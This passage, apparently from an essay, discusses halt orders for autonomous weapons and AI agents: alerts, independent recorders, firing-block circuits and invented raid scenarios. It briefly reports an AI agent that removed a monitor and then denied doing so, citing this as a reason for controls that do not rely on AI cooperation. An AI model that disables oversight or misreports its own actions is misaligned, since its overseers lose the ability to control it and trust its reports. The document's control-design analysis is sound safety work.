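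Such an alert could save more time than a bare notice that the force has stopped, because its recipients can start checking the officer's explanation immediately. Suppose the halted batteries in the invented raid keep their sensors on and can restart within five minutes of release. With five minutes to notice the halt, 15 to verify it and five to release the batteries, the freeze lasts 30 minutes and 180 weapons get through. If the sensor data cut verification to five minutes, the freeze lasts 20 minutes and 140 weapons get through. Other people would still have to decide whether to override the halt.

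The machines can also keep reporting after they stop. At the strait, the first alert might show nothing unusual, but a second one when the fleet sailed would give the officer's colleagues a strong reason to doubt the story about a malfunction. Harms (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?* about AI agents that lose the person they answer to. He once thought that such an agent should leave a note and shut down. He now prefers an agent that stops acting but remains aware, because people can correct its mistake more easily if it can still listen.

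The record would help investigators later. A bribed officer who claimed that the drones had mistaken fishing boats for landing craft would have to explain why the drones' data showed no mistake. An honest officer could use the same data in their defence, which might ease the fear of a treason charge. Perez proposes giving supervisors and independent evaluators of civilian AI an enforceable right to the evidence that a stop must be based on. A similar right for military investigators would keep the officer's own department from controlling the evidence.

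Given the incidents at OpenAI, neither the halt nor the record of events should depend on the AI's cooperation. A separate circuit could block the firing command whenever a valid halt order arrives, whatever the targeting software computes. An agent that removed a monitor and then denied it would not be a reliable source on its own conduct, so a separate recorder could copy the orders and sensor data to another site as they come in.

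This design leaves the state exposed in the first minutes. In the raid, 140 weapons still get through, compared with 60 if the machines had correctly refused the order, so keeping the halt reliable lets 80 more through. The design also doesn't help if the officers who receive the alert are accomplices, or if they get so many routine alerts from maintenance and drills that they stop reading them.

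An insider could halt the relay aircraft that carry the alerts, so the alerts should travel over equipment that no halt order can switch off. An enemy could also jam the alerts. Each battery could send a short status message every minute, so that a sudden silence would be a warning, though in wartime silence might only mean ordinary jamming.

False evidence remains a danger even when people make the decision. If an enemy creates convincing radar tracks of an incoming raid, the alert will pass them on, and frightened colleagues may override an honest order halting a faulty battery that was firing at airliners. Comparing the data with another service's radar would help, but takes time. The battery has at least stopped while people argue, whereas a machine that refused the order would still be firing.

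During a coup, the alert could endanger an honest holder. If an officer halts the robots surrounding parliament, any plotters among the other holders learn at once who gave the order. The system could withhold the name for the first hour, but then loyal colleagues would not know whom to ask why the force had stopped.
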